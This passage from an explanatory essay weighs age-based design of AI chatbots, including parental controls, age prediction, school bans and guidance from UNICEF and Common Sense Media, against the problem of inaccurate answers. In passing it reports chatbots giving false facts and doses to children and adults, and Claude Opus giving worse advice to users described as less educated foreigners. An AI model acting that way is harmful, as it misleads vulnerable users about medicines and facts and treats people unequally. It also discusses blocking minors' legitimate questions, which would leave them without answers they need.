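One of their examples of success is an exchange with an eighth grader. The chatbot declined to explain how the app worked, so he asked when the first Jordan shoe was made. It said they "were released in 1984". Nike made shoes for Michael Jordan that year but didn't sell Air Jordans to the public until 1985. The answer was on topic and suitable for his age, but at best imprecise. A child who saw the chatbot refuse unsuitable questions might reasonably conclude that it was equally careful about its facts.

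Limiting a chatbot to a few subjects could improve accuracy if the designers also gave it a collection of checked texts and made it answer only from those. A museum could do this with a chatbot about its own fossils. *Ask Me Anything* instead relied on what the model had learned in training.

Companies also adapt their general chatbots for young people. Parental controls let a parent restrict features or hours of use, and age prediction uses a person's activity to estimate whether they are under 18. OpenAI has introduced both for ChatGPT, which applies stricter limits to users it treats as minors, mainly on subjects such as sex, violence and self-harm. These limits may prevent serious harm, but they don't give the model any new facts. A fifteen-year-old who asks about Halvorin could still read "four hours", because a filter for unsuitable content wouldn't block that answer.

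Guidance from outside the companies addresses accuracy somewhat more directly. In its guidance on AI, UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, calls for safety, privacy, transparency, and explanations that children can understand. A child who understands that a chatbot predicts text has a better reason to doubt its answers. But the guidance is a set of principles and doesn't include a test that products must pass or an acceptable error rate.

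Common Sense Media found that Google's AI search gave invented information to children's accounts. In 2025 it recommended that children aged 5 and under not use chatbots at all, that 6- to 12-year-olds use them only with an adult, and that teenagers use them alone only for schoolwork and creative projects. Supervision could help with false answers, because an adult can read the leaflet that a six-year-old can't. But the adult has to notice that an answer needs checking, and adults accepted most of Theta's wrong answers.

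The exception for schoolwork is only partly reassuring, because the chatbot in the Turkish experiment often got the pupils' math problems wrong. Current models are much better at math, so the choice of model may now matter more than the type of task.

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, have announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported in September 2026 (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

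A classroom ban keeps out false answers along with everything else a chatbot might write, but pupils can still use chatbots and see AI search summaries at home. It also takes away a chance to practice finding mistakes under supervision, as pupils did in the French workshop. However, the Turkish pupils who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot later did worse in an exam, so a school may have good reason for a ban even if the chatbot is never wrong.

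### Whether products should treat people differently by age

Age limits can deprive people of useful answers. The Latvian 16-year-old who asked how many ibuprofen tablets she could take in a day had a sensible question, and she might not have wanted to ask an adult. A rule that blocked medical questions from minors would protect her from a wrong answer, but models should be fairly reliable on widely used painkillers.

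Age is also only a rough guide to who needs protection, since the retired pharmacist and her neighbor with dementia are both eighty. Older people notice condescension. One participant who heard the blunt Robin objected to its "little digs" and asked who wanted AI to nag them in their own home.

Accuracy matters for other users too. A forty-year-old who asks about Halvorin gets the same answer, "four hours," and will probably believe it. If a company restricts children's accounts without fixing the error, parents can still read the wrong answer and give the extra dose. A limit on children's accounts would not have helped the parent who asked Google about a child's bumped head.

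People who favor design by age can accept all of this and still point out that age sometimes changes the right answer. A medicine leaflet gives different doses for children and adults, and people generally don't find that condescending. If a chatbot has the user's age, it can tell a young child to fetch a parent or ask an eighty-year-old about her kidneys and her other medicines. These responses take age into account because it affects the answer, without assuming that the person is gullible.

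Even this use of age has risks. A company has to ask for users' ages or estimate them, which reduces privacy and produces mistakes. The system then withholds some answers from adults it mistakes for teenagers and fails to protect children it mistakes for adults. Personal details can also make answers worse, as they did when Claude Opus received biographies of less educated foreign users. But Kempermann and colleagues found that details about highly vulnerable people made the advice they received somewhat safer. Developers would have to test each use of age by asking the same question with and without the user's age.

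Restrictions on access are easier to defend for young children than for older adults. A six-year-old can't judge the risks herself, her parents already decide which medicines and websites she can use, and the restriction ends as she grows up. An eighty-year-old has the same right to take a risk as a forty-year-old, and a limit based on her age would never end. If an older woman with dementia needs stricter settings, she and her family could choose them because of her memory problems, while older adults without such problems keep the ordinary version.

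Companies can add some protections without knowing users' ages. The short reminder that Yu and colleagues tested alongside source labels didn't make answers harder for older adults to understand. A company could show this reminder to everyone who asks about medicines or money. It could also make its chatbot decline to answer when two of its answers to the same question disagree.
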